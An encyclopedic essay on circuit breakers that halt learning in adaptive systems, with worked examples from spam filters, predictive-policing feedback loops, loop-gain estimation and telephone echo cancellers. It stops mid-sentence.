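# Circuit breakers for adaptive systems: halting learning when performance declines

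## What it means to halt learning in a running system

An adaptive system is a machine or program whose parameters or behaviour keep changing after deployment in response to incoming data. Spam filters, advertising models and some flight controllers work this way. An update is a single change made by the learning process, from a small parameter adjustment to a new model version. A circuit breaker (or breaker) for an adaptive system consists of a monitor and a rule that stops updates when the monitored signal gets bad enough. When the signal meets the rule's condition, the breaker trips, which halts updates and, in most designs, alerts an engineer.

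The name comes from electrical engineering, where a circuit breaker interrupts a current too strong for the equipment and, unlike a fuse, can close again afterwards. The term entered finance after the crash of October 1987, when a presidential commission called for "circuit-breaker mechanisms" such as coordinated trading halts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988). Software engineers then used it for a component that cuts off calls to a failing service. Michael Nygard's book *Release It* popularized this pattern, according to the article *Circuit Breaker* (2014). The software version has three states: closed (requests pass), open (requests fail at once) and half-open (a few trial requests pass, and the breaker closes if they succeed). A 2024 method for blocking harmful outputs of language models has the same name but does not halt learning.

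### A spam filter that updates every hour

For example, an email provider might run a spam filter that updates once an hour. The filter scores each incoming message and sends it to the inbox or the spam folder. Users who find a message in the wrong place press "Report spam" or "Not spam". At the end of the hour, the learning process turns the messages and reports into training examples and uses them to adjust the filter's parameters. The adjusted filter then sorts the next hour's mail.

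Gmail has long relied on the same components. In *The War Against Spam*, an early account of Google's system, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain that speed matters because the source and content of spam can change hourly during a dedicated campaign, such as a phishing attack on one bank's customers. A filter that learns from a small number of fresh reports can catch up within hours, but one still using last month's parameters would miss much of the spam.

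The same cycle can also ruin the filter. Users label only its mistakes, and many users label nothing. Suppose a new campaign gets 10,000 messages into inboxes and one recipient in five reports it. If the learning process counts every unreported message as good mail, it gets 8,000 wrongly labeled examples and 2,000 correctly labeled ones, and the next hour's filter will let the campaign through with more confidence. Taylor and colleagues describe this problem, though the figures here are invented. They consider the opposite case, good mail sent to spam, worse. Few people look in their spam folder, so users correct hardly any of these mistakes.

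Some of the bad feedback is deliberate. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's classifier by reporting masses of spam as "not spam". But a filter can also go wrong without an attacker. The manual for *sa-learn*, the training tool of the widely used open-source filter SpamAssassin, describes training a classifier on its own verdicts, so that it "reinforces its own decisions". SpamAssassin does not support this method because the project's experiments strongly indicated that it does not work well. The Stalwart mail server does allow automatic training examples but, according to Stalwart's *Automatic learning*, only from messages whose classification is certain for some reason independent of the classifier.

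A decline can be self-correcting or self-reinforcing. In a self-correcting decline, continued learning would restore performance. For example, a new spam campaign gets through, users report it, and the filter adjusts. In a self-reinforcing decline, continued learning makes performance worse because the filter's errors supply its next training examples. The loop gain, which is the factor by which each pass through the cycle multiplies an error, determines which kind of decline occurs. Both kinds first appear on the provider's dashboard as more spam in people's inboxes.

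### The five parts of a breaker

Any breaker needs a signal, a reference to compare it with, a rule, an action and a procedure for re-entry.

The ideal signal for the spam filter would be the share of spam among delivered messages, but only the recipients can judge that, and most of them don't report it. The provider therefore needs a proxy signal, a quantity that stands in for an outcome that is unseen or arrives late. One option is complaints per thousand delivered messages, though complaints can fall because the filter improved or because users stopped bothering to complain. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitored learning system with two clocks. Measures that depend on correct answers, such as accuracy, are delayed until those answers arrive. Checks on the incoming data alone run without delay and can catch a broken feed before it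 shows up in any accuracy figure. The time between the start of a harmful change and the circuit breaker tripping is the detection delay.

Many monitors use slightly older data as the reference for recent data, so the result depends on where the boundary between the two falls. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, give the example of a quantity whose average climbs steadily. If the record is cut in the middle, neither half matches where the quantity started or where it stands now. When performance declines slowly, a recent reference also declines. The alternative is a fixed reference. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) evaluates each proposed update against a fixed outside test. There, a simple rule based on the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) reacted late and often raised false alarms, because the loss fluctuates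 between small batches of data. For a spam filter, though, a fixed test set slowly goes out of date. Many operators will also want a frozen copy, an earlier version that receives no updates and sorts the same mail for comparison.

The rule specifies what to do based on the comparison. In a robotics experiment, *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), the rule restored the previous version whenever performance fell more than 15% below the median of the last three training rounds. Such a rule can react only after a bad update has reached the running system. A gate is a test that an update must pass before it takes effect. Bursztein recommends a gate for spam filters that requires each new classifier to correctly classify a curated set of attacks and normal messages before launch.

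A circuit breaker can respond in several ways, most of which SpamAssassin offers as ordinary settings and commands. An administrator can switch off automatic learning, which is effectively a freeze, since updates stop while the filter keeps sorting mail with what it has already learned. Restoring a backup of the learned database is a rollback to an earlier saved version. Clearing the database is a reset, which discards what the filter has learned and lets learning start again. After a reset, the learned component stays inactive until it has seen enough messages, and the hand-written rules work alone as a fallback. An operator who knows which reports were false could use a more selective command that makes the filter forget particular messages.

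A rollback loses the least progress when the last good version is recent. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes an automated system for repeatedly retraining small language models. One of its models, a spam filter for text messages, swung back and forth during retraining. Extra spam examples made it catch more spam but block more good messages, and extra good messages had the reverse effect. The system caught each overcorrection with a regression check instead of adding more corrections. *SOLAR* (2026) uses the name "Circuit-Breaker" for a rollback during the initial training of language models. A severe jump in the loss aborts the run and restores the last safe state. The breaker never tripped in the main runs, so those runs don't show whether its threshold is set correctly.

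Resets are more drastic, and they performed poorly in at least one setting. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) studies monitors that predict robot failures and keep learning after deployment. On all six test suites, a monitor that reset whenever a detector signalled a change ranked below one that never learned. Late detection explains only part of this, because the study's own learner also did worse when its output layer was reset at the true moment of each change than when it continued without a reset.

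Instead of halting learning completely, a provider can have the system learn in smaller steps. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) points out that when a system updates almost continuously, the question of when to retrain becomes one of how much to learn from each observation. The hourly filter could give each report less weight while the provider investigates.

Re-entry covers the conditions and steps by which learning resumes, and it is where the analogy with software breakers is weakest. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* assumes that the failing service is repaired while the breaker is open, for instance by restarting a component, so a timer and a few trial requests are a reasonable way to decide when to resume. Waiting does not fix a spam filter's poisoned training data. If the false reports are still in the queue when learning resumes, the filter will learn from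 them again. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore tie the length of a hold to its cause. A hold for corrupted data lasts until the data look sound again or a long time limit expires, whereas a hold for a poor new model can end early in an emergency. On one test stream, which they added after seeing their main results, learning resumed under this arrangement but not under a single waiting period. The spam filter could still have a half-open state, in which the provider applies new updates to a small share of accounts first.

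### A frozen model still acts

Unlike a trading halt, which stops trading, a halt to learning leaves the system running. A frozen spam filter still classifies every message, and if it was already damaged when the breaker tripped, it stays damaged. A freeze therefore often needs a rollback too. Stopping the filter as well would mean holding back mail. For emergencies, Bursztein advises operators to have controls ready to delay or halt processing while they debug a classifier.

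A frozen model can also get worse over time. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) followed a classifier of Stack Exchange questions for 52 weeks without retraining. Its ROC-AUC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45. Retraining every quarter brought the score back up each time. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) likewise shows a widening gap between a model from January 2012 and one updated monthly. The speed of the decline depends on the field, so the forum result can't be used to estimate how quickly a flight controller would get worse. Spam campaigns change by the hour, so freezing a spam filter for even a few days is a serious problem. In a stable environment, a freeze may even help slightly. In simulations in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, the learning monitor's ROC-AUC before any change occurred was up to 0.038 lower than that of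 its frozen counterpart.

### When falling performance calls for more learning

The central difficulty for every breaker is that performance falls both when learning has gone wrong and when the world has changed, which is when the system most needs to learn. Sadeghian and colleagues describe this problem in terms of drift and corruption. In real drift, the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed, and the model should adapt. In corruption, an upstream fault has altered the data but not that relation, so adapting is a mistake. Both can produce the same rise in errors, so a monitor that only counts errors may be unable to distinguish them.

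Even in hindsight, operators cannot always tell which of the two it was. Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that operators can rarely verify whether a detected change was real, because real data streams do not come with a record of when the world changed. Better performance after an alarm is weak evidence that the change was real. Detectors that raise more alarms tend to do better up to a point, apparently because each alarm triggers retraining on recent data, whether or not anything had changed. One response is to design the learning process to ignore passing errors and react to lasting ones. *Black-Mamba* (2026), which presents a forecasting method of this type, notes that settings that suited the test period can prove too cautious or too reactive in use, and that somebody has to monitor this as well.

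A frozen copy of the filter can partly help identify the cause of a decline. If the live filter gets worse while the copy holds steady on the same mail, the recent updates are probably the cause. If both get worse, the mail has probably changed, though a fault in the data feed would look the same. A new campaign that the live filter is learning to accept may also get past the copy just as often at first.

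### Two errors and what they cost

A breaker can halt a system that was recovering, or leave one running that was getting steadily worse. The simplest case of the first error is a false alarm, in which the breaker trips although no harmful change has occurred. A trip during a self-correcting decline does more harm, because the freeze preserves a weakness that the next few updates would have removed. The provider's users then receive the new phishing campaign for as long as the halt lasts. The opposite error lets bad updates accumulate, and the later the halt, the further back the provider must go to find a clean version. Statistical rules for setting an alarm can reduce one error by allowing more of the other, but the right balance depends on how much harm each does.

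In 1988, financial regulators debated when to halt trading. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility* reports that Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, wanted halts only when the market's own processes were breaking down, not in "an orderly market which happens to be weak and dropping sharply". Robert Kirby, a member of the presidential commission, preferred short, frequent halts after much smaller falls, so that they would become routine.

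The first market-wide halt in the United States, on 27 October 1997, bore out Greenspan's worry. It began when the Dow Jones index was down 4.54%, a fall seen on 11 earlier days since 1945. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission found little evidence of strain that would have justified the halt, according to their *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998). They also thought that fear of the second trigger, which would close the market for the day, may have sped up selling after trading resumed. The index reached that trigger 24 minutes later. The next day it closed 4.71% higher. A breaker can thus influence the signal it monitors. Spam filters have a similar weakness, since an attacker who can trip the breaker with false reports could stop the filter from learning just before a new campaign.

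*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* contains a small test of how often a decline in a learning system corrects itself. The experimenters damaged a robot's skill modules twelve times by adding random noise to their parameters, and in one arm of the experiment they let every damaged version go into use. Performance dropped by 14.5% on average, and in eleven of the twelve cases about one further round of training repaired it. The twelfth did not recover within its observation window. These results favour letting training continue, but in each case the damage happened only once and the training data stayed sound. If the feedback is poisoned or self-generated, another round of training may well deepen the decline.

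Sadeghian and colleagues compared whole policies on 13 data streams, and their results give reason for caution about breakers. They had predicted that a system able to retrain, alert or roll back would beat simpler policies everywhere, but it did not. When one retraining cost no more than one wrong prediction, removing the trial stage for new models, and with it the rollback, improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. Even on the stream designed around corrupted data, the system rolled back but still lost to policies that only retrained. At higher retraining costs, it beat the most common alternatives on four streams, but only within limited cost ranges. However, the experiments assigned the same cost to every wrong prediction. An email provider would be unlikely to do that, because a phishing message in the inbox can harm a customer far more than an advertisement can.

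## Predictive policing: when a decline feeds on itself

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur, and police departments send patrols there. The patrols record the crime they find, and the software learns from those records to make its next forecast. If a department follows a forecast and sends too many officers to one neighborhood, they will find more crime there than elsewhere, and their records will seem to justify the choice. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) still lists this loop among the risks of crime mapping and of systems that recommend stops and searches.

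*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to a model simple enough to solve. It distinguishes discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents bring to the police. In the model, only discovered incidents depend on where the software sends patrols.

### An urn with two colors

In Ensign and colleagues' model, one officer covers two neighborhoods, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the department draws a ball to decide where the officer goes, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds a ball of that neighborhood's color. The share of black balls is both the system's estimate of B's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to B. They judge the result by whether each neighborhood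 gets patrols in proportion to its crime.

If both neighborhoods have the same crime rate, the urn does not reliably settle on an even split. Its long-run mix is random, with a distribution that depends only on the starting balls. With one ball of each color at the start, every final split is equally likely, from all patrols in A to all patrols in B. If an officer instead chose the neighborhood by tossing a fair coin, the records would converge on the correct even split.

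Unequal crime rates make the problem worse. Suppose a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time, so B should get 52.4% of patrols. With probability 1, the urn eventually sends the officer to B every day. When patrols are split evenly, 52.4% of new records come from B, which is the right share. But those records send more patrols to B, which find crime at the higher rate again, so the model counts the same small difference repeatedly.

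If a department with many patrols retrained every month on only the previous month's finds, the odds in favor of B would grow by a factor of 1.1 each month. Starting from an even split, B would have about 91% of the patrols after two years. The urn drifts more slowly because the old balls stay in it.

### The Oakland simulation and the correction

Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn model on data from Oakland, California. Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already used these data to simulate PredPol, a commercial program that assumes, as earthquake models do, that each incident briefly raises the expected rate of others nearby. Lum (2017), in *Societal Consequences of Biased Data in Predictive Policing*, points out that police records are neither complete nor representative. The Oakland figures are an extreme case. The area with the most records had 609 past incidents, the next had 379,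 and a randomly chosen area had 7. Lum and Isaac used public health data to estimate daily drug crime in the same three areas at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36. The top area had 87 times as many records as the random one but only about 1.6 times the estimated crime.

The past incidents served as the starting balls. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. Each simulation covered 1,000 days and was repeated 1,000 times. The top area should have received 56.7% of patrols when paired with the runner-up and 61.0% when paired with the random area, but with discovered incidents alone it received 100% in both cases.

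Adding reported incidents with equal weight reduced the error but did not eliminate it. For these crime rates, the paper's formula for an urn that never loses balls gives long-run values of about 60% and 66%. Even that result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, regardless of how many police are present.

To correct for this, the department draws a second ball after each find and adds the new record only if that ball is the other color. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the department drops about 90% of the finds from A and 10% of those from B, which cancels the effect of the uneven patrols. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample. With this change, the simulated urns settled near the true shares.

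The same filter works on PredPol's input without changing the program. In 300 simulated one-year runs, PredPol's ordinary forecasts fluctuated wildly and did not settle on the right split, while forecasts from the filtered data fluctuated around it. The filter is an alternative to a halt because it lowers the loop gain and lets learning continue. However, it corrects for how often officers visit a neighborhood, not for what they do there. If they search harder in one neighborhood, the filtered records stay skewed, and Ensign and colleagues concede that their solution might then fail.

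### Why a breaker on forecast error would stay silent

A breaker that compared forecasts with incoming records would miss the whole process. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, an even split of patrols implies that half of the new records will come from B, but the actual share is 52.4%, an error of 2.4 points. When B has 90% of patrols, it supplies 90.8% of records, and the error is 0.8 points. At 99%, the error is below 0.1 points. The forecasts match the records more closely as the patrols move further from the correct split. Finds per patrol also rise, from 10.5% to nearly 11%, so a second dashboard measure would appear to show improvement too.

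Whether this counts as a decline depends on the goal. A department that wanted only the most finds per patrol should send its officer to B every day. The model also holds crime rates fixed, so patrols never deter anyone. If they did, heavy patrolling would reduce crime in B, and part of the loop would run in the opposite direction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes these two mechanisms. In a model feedback loop, earlier predictions determine which data the model gets, and in an outcome feedback loop, decisions change the outcomes themselves. The effects of either may become visible only after long use.

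### Objections from the field and later simulations

The main reply came from researchers close to PredPol. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, object that most deployed systems learn from crimes reported by the public, such as burglary, rather than from arrests. They analyzed a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 target areas, drawn either by the algorithm or by a human analyst. The ethnic makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on algorithm days, but arrests per crime did not rise.

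This is good evidence against an immediate effect of the software on who gets arrested, but much weaker evidence about a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated within the same divisions, so a slow distortion of the crime records would have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also can't show whether arrests were biased on all days, and they are pessimistic about systems that learn from arrests or from crimes that police can choose whether to pursue. Two of them had worked on the original 2015 study of the trial, and R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* notes that several of that study's authors held a financial stake in PredPol.

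Differences in how often victims report crime can also skew predictions. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá and trained models only on victims' reports. The models placed fewer hot spots in districts where victims report less, whatever the actual crime rate. Patrols did not affect the data, so halting updates would not have removed this skew. Planners can at least choose crimes whose reporting depends little on police presence. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, based its forecasts on homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault for that reason.

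Simple methods can also create feedback loops. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore with PredPol and with hot-spot maps, which mark where past crime was densest. Both developed feedback loops. Averaged over the period, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of eight settings and had the smallest gap in police presence between Black and White neighborhoods in five. By the last day, however, a hot-spot map based on a year of data was the most accurate in six settings, and the researchers concluded that PredPol amplified bias faster. In some settings the loop sent too many officers to White neighborhoods, so which neighborhoods get too many depends on the city. The simulation treats recorded crime as all crime, so it misses crime that was never recorded.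 Still, its results suggest that a circuit breaker that replaced PredPol with hot-spot maps would not remove the feedback loop.

Semsar and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment in which Chapman and colleagues ran PredPol on randomly distributed crime. Hot spots formed within 48 simulated days, but none formed when the experimenters removed the feedback. Chapman and colleagues attributed the hot spots to the model. Semsar and colleagues reply that sending police only to the ten top-ranked areas might have produced the same pattern.

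### Loop gain

In these loops, each cycle multiplies the gap between a system's performance and its normal level by the loop gain, g. With g = 0.7, a 10-point fall shrinks to 7, 4.9 and then 3.4 points. With g = 1.2, it grows to 12, 14.4 and then 17.3. A breaker set to trip at 10 points halts both systems at the same moment, although the first would have recovered half of its loss within two cycles.

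The urn with equal crime rates has a gain of exactly 1, so on average tomorrow's mix equals today's and an early chance imbalance persists. In the monthly variant above, the odds on B have a gain of 1.1. A real loop seldom keeps the same gain forever, if only because no neighborhood can get more than 100% of the patrols.

The gain can also be negative, and each cycle then overshoots to the other side. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example in which the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise. Every retraining corrects the last mistake and creates the opposite one, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

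### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues call predictions performative when they influence what they predict, as when a bank charges a risky borrower more interest and thereby makes default likelier. They ask when a model that somebody keeps retraining on the data it has influenced will stop changing. Their answer depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity (ε) is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The shift is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another.
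- Smoothness (β) limits how abruptly the slope of the loss, which tells the learning process which way to adjust, can change when the data or the parameters change.
- Strong convexity (γ) is the minimum curvature of the loss. A sharply curved loss has a well-defined lowest point, which a small push moves only a little.

If the parameters change by one unit, the data shift by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the curvature of the loss is at least γ, the new best parameters differ from the old ones by at most εβ/γ. This ratio is an upper limit on the size of the loop gain. If it is below 1, meaning that the sensitivity ε is less than the convexity γ divided by the smoothness β, every retraining brings the model closer to a single resting point. With ε = 0.2, β = 3 and γ = 1, the limit is 0.6, so each retraining reduces the remaining distance to that point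 by at least 40%.

The condition guarantees convergence even in the worst case, so a system that violates it may still settle. But Perdomo and colleagues show with examples that retraining may never converge if any one of the three assumptions fails. The condition is also hard for an operator to check. Smoothness and convexity follow from the chosen loss, but sensitivity depends on how people and institutions react to the model, which the operator usually doesn't know.

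The point where retraining settles is not necessarily a good one. In another of their examples, a forecast shifts the probability of the event it concerns. Suppose the best parameter would be 0.2 if forecasts had no influence, and each forecast adds a fifth of its own parameter to the correct value, a gain of 0.2. Retraining then moves the parameter from 0.2 to 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, and it settles at 0.25. The parameter with the lowest error, once the forecast's own influence counts, is 0.333, which further retraining never reaches. The runaway urn is a harsher case, because once every patrol goes to B, retraining on the finds gives the same allocation again. Convergence shows that the allocation has stopped changing, but the patrols may still be in the wrong place.

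### Can anyone measure the gain in time?

If operators knew g, they could set a breaker to trip only when g exceeded 1. The obvious way to estimate g is to record the deviation after each cycle and measure how much of it carries over to the next. For a stable process in which each deviation is g times the last one plus fresh noise, the standard error of this estimate is about √((1 − g²)/n), where n is the number of observations. With g = 0.9 and 50 observations, the standard error is about 0.06. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.78 to 1.02, so 50 cycles are too few to rule out a gain of 1.

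Ruling out a gain of 1 takes about 73 cycles when the true gain is 0.9, 150 when it is 0.95 and more than 750 when it is 0.99. A spam filter that retrains hourly completes 73 cycles in three days, but a police department that retrains monthly needs six years. Estimates from short series also tend to be slightly too low, which makes a dangerous loop look safer. A runaway loop eventually becomes easy to recognize, but by then the damage is large. If the true gain is 1.05, the deviation grows elevenfold in 50 cycles.

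Performance can also carry over from one cycle to the next without any loop, simply because the world changes slowly, and more observations do not solve this problem. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, make this point about a search engine, where today's and tomorrow's predictions are nearly always strongly correlated. They propose adding a little random noise to each published prediction and checking whether it reappears in the next one. Since the noise is unrelated to anything else, it can only reappear through a loop. The share of the noise that reappears is the loop gain for one cycle.

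The method needs a lot of data. When the added noise is half as large as the natural variation, the standard error is about 0.28 with 50 predictions and 0.006 with 100,000. A search engine can easily collect 100,000 predictions. Wager and colleagues tested the method on that scale by adding artificial feedback to a real classifier's logs, and recovered the approximate shape of the feedback loop. Adding more noise would reduce the number of predictions needed, but as *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) notes, it also makes the predictions that users get worse.

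### Freezing as an experiment

An operator who cannot estimate the gain can still freeze updates to test whether they were causing the decline. If the decline stops, they probably were. If it continues, the cause may lie outside the system, or in data and behavior that the system has already altered.

In the monthly patrol example, freezing the model when B receives 80% of patrols would stop the drift. That would correctly show that the updates were causing it, but the allocation would stay wrong. Patrols would also keep collecting 80% or more of their records in B, and the drift would resume as soon as the model learned from them.

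A decline that continues after a freeze is harder to interpret. Wager and colleagues describe a classifier that judges whether a search result is news, partly by how often people click on it. Featuring a result brings more clicks, which raise its score and keep it featured. This loop runs through the classifier's inputs while its parameters stay fixed, so freezing the parameters would not stop it. An operator who saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that the classifier had no feedback loop. Similarly, residents who stopped calling the police because of earlier patrols would not start again on the day of the freeze.

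Even a clean recovery may not show that halting the updates helped. Breakers trip when the signal is unusually bad, which is partly chance, so the next readings would tend to be closer to normal anyway. To check, operators can freeze a randomly chosen half of the districts, each with its own model and records, while the rest keep learning. Outside changes affect both halves, so a lasting difference between them comes from the updates. Switching the system off would be a stronger test, but Wager and colleagues doubt that it is practical where other software depends on the predictions and nobody knows what should replace them.

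### Comparison groups that the system never touches

Comparing frozen and learning districts shows what the updates do, but the records in both groups still come from patrols that the software directed. A department can address this by sending some patrols to randomly chosen places. What these patrols find gives an estimate of where crime occurs that is free of the bias from uneven visits, and it provides the reference that the breaker on forecast error lacked. Random patrols will also detect a real change in crime across the city, so if only the software's allocation shifts, the feedback loop is the more likely cause. Officers' behavior on a visit can still skew what they find, and random patrols subject people to police attention for the sake of measurement.

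Data from such a group can also stabilize the loop if the model learns from them. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), when a fixed share of the data does not respond to the model, the limit on the gain shrinks by that share. If a quarter of the data is unaffected, a limit of 1.2 falls to 0.9, and retraining is certain to settle.

Researchers have recently developed formal tests for loops based on random assignment. Ordinary drift detectors detect changes in the data but cannot determine whether the model caused them. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that replaces the model's predictions for some cases with a fixed pattern, which is reversed at regular intervals. If cases of a certain kind become more common after receiving a certain prediction, the predictions are influencing the data. The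 test worked well on simulated loops, especially with long intervals, but became less sensitive as more cases went to the live model. Each run used 100,000 cases, and the test falsely detected a loop in up to 20% of runs without one, although the threshold for each statistical test was 1%.

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) assigns predictions at random before any model goes into use and checks whether the outcomes differ. It also derives how many cases this takes, and calls the situations in which a given number is too small "regions of indistinguishability". The formula applies to any comparison of two rates, including how often random patrols find crime. To distinguish a rate of 10% from 20%, a department needs about 98 random patrols in each neighborhood. To distinguish 10% from 11%, it needs about 7,200 in each, which would take one officer making one patrol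 a day 40 years to complete across two neighborhoods. Even then, the test would miss the difference about half the time.

A breaker can work with less, because it only has to detect that the allocation has become badly wrong. Suppose 99% of the urn's balls have become black. A hundred random patrols, split evenly, would find about five crimes in A and five or six in B. If the urn's estimate were right, only about 1% of the crimes found would be in A.

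## Echo cancellers: freeze, or adapt faster?

A telephone echo canceller makes thousands of updates a second, while a police department that retrains its model monthly may wait years to find out whether its updates do harm. Engineers have built circuit breakers for echo cancellers since the 1970s. These breakers can halt learning and let it resume many times in one call, without supervision.

Telephone echo has two sources. On a landline, the junction between a two-wire and a four-wire link reflects part of the caller's voice. *An Adaptive Echo Canceller* (1967), a Bell System paper, put this echo about 15 decibels (dB) below the speech on average, but only 6 dB below it (about half the amplitude) in extreme cases. In a speakerphone or a video call, the microphone picks up sound from the loudspeaker. In both cases, callers hear their own voice come back, and a longer delay makes the echo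 more disturbing.

### How the canceller learns the echo path

Engineers call the distant caller the far end and the person beside the microphone the near end. The far-end voice leaves the loudspeaker, bounces off walls and furniture, and reaches the microphone as a series of delayed, weakened copies. The canceller keeps one number, a weight, for each possible delay. It multiplies the recent loudspeaker samples by these weights, adds up the results to predict the echo, and subtracts the prediction from the microphone signal:

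e(n) = d(n) − Σ wₖ x(n−k)

The difference, e(n), is the error, and it is also the sound that goes to the far end. A common learning rule, normalized least mean squares (NLMS), then adjusts every weight:

new wₖ = wₖ + μ · e(n) · x(n−k) / Σ x(n−i)²

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of the current sample. A telephone line typically carries 8,000 samples a second.
- x(n) is the loudspeaker sample at time n, and d(n) is the microphone sample.
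- wₖ is the weight for a delay of k samples. The filter has N weights, and both sums run over the N most recent loudspeaker samples, with k and i counting back from 0 to N − 1.
- μ is the step size, usually between 0 and 1.

A positive error means the prediction was too low, so wₖ goes up if the loudspeaker sample from k steps ago was also positive. Dividing by the sum of squares keeps loud passages from causing oversized changes. With μ = 0.2, the new weights would have made the error on the same sample one-fifth smaller.

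### What near-end speech does to the weights

When both people talk at once (double-talk), the near-end voice is part of the microphone signal and therefore part of the error. The learning rule adjusts the filter as if the voice were echo that the filter had failed to predict. For example, if a filter's single weight is already at the correct value of 0.4 and the loudspeaker sample is 0.5, the echo is 0.2 and the filter cancels it. If the near-end voice adds 0.3, the error is 0.3, and with μ = 0.5 the weight moves by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.7. A filter with a thousand weights moves each one much less, but it does so 8,000 times a second, and these changes are unrelated to the echo path.

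How far the weights stray depends on the step size, μ. Valin's *On Adjusting the Learning Rate in Frequency Domain Echo Cancellation With Double-Talk* analyzes the simple case in which both voices behave like white noise, with no relation between one sample and the next. If double-talk continues, the leftover echo settles at the power of the near-end voice divided by (2/μ − 1). Suppose both people speak equally loudly and the line returns a quarter of the power, the extreme case of 1967. The leftover echo then has four times the power it would have without a canceller if μ = 1, and a little under half if μ = 0.2.

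This decline corrects itself once the near-end speaker stops, because the same updates pull the weights back. In Valin's white-noise model, a filter with 1,024 weights and μ = 0.2 halves its squared weight error in about a quarter of a second, though recovery takes longer with real speech. Freezing is still better if the echo path has stayed the same, because the weights learned before the interruption will still be correct after it. Without a freeze, the far-end speaker would hear an echo every time the two people talked at once.

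### The Geigel rule

The oldest widely used detector needs only the two signal levels. As Vu, Ding and Bouchard, in *A Double-Talk Detection Algorithm Using a Psychoacoustic Auditory Model*, set it out, the Geigel rule declares double-talk when

|d(n)| > T × the largest of |x(n)|, |x(n−1)|, …, |x(n−N+1)|

where T is a threshold. If the line at least halves the amplitude of whatever it reflects, an echo can't exceed half the recent loudspeaker peak, so anything larger must contain near-end speech, and T = 0.5. With a recent peak of 0.8, the limit is 0.4. A microphone sample of 0.3 could be pure echo, and learning continues. A sample of 0.5 could not, and the canceller freezes its weights.

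Learning then stays frozen until the detector has found no double-talk for longer than a set hold time, which was 30 milliseconds (240 samples) in Vu and colleagues' tests. Without a hold, the canceller would start learning again between the peaks of a single vowel, because speech swings through zero hundreds of times a second. A timer is a sensible way to decide when to resume learning here, unlike with the poisoned spam filter, because near-end speech ends without anyone having to repair anything.

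The rule misses quiet near-end speech. On an average line, with the echo 15 dB down, a loudspeaker peak of 0.8 returns as about 0.14. The near-end voice can then add another 0.26 before the total reaches the limit of 0.4, and until then it affects the weight updates.

The assumption behind T = 0.5 fails in a room. Nothing guarantees that the air between a loudspeaker and a microphone halves the amplitude, and the echo path changes whenever somebody moves. Vu and colleagues tested three detectors with the measured echo path of a small conference room, setting each to give false alarms on 10% of samples. The Geigel rule missed far more double-talk than the other two. Engineers still use it because it needs so little computation. *Gaussian-trigonometric functional link artificial neural network* (2026) describes an experiment on distorted loudspeaker echo that uses the Geigel rule with T = 1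 to suspend learning.

More accurate detectors check how closely the microphone signal follows the loudspeaker signal. One measure of this is coherence, which is near 1 when the microphone picks up only echo and falls when a second voice joins in. Tashev reduced the share of wrongly classified frames from 2.94% to 1.26% in *Coherence Based Double Talk Detector with Soft Decision* by computing a probability of double-talk instead of comparing coherence with a fixed threshold. All the test recordings used the same arrangement of loudspeakers and microphone, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works when the microphone moves.

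### Double-talk or a new path

When the error suddenly rises, the near-end person may have started to speak, in which case the canceller should freeze. Or somebody may have moved the microphone, so that the weights describe a path that no longer exists, and the canceller should adapt as fast as it can. The spam filter poses the same problem of telling drift from corruption, but here an engineer can write down how each cause would affect the signals.

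Bershad and Tourneret (2006), in *Echo Cancellation*, derived a test for exactly this choice. It is a likelihood-ratio test, which computes how probable the observed signals would be under each explanation and picks an explanation according to the ratio. Their canceller has a main filter that does the cancelling and a shadow filter that keeps learning. The test relies on strong assumptions:

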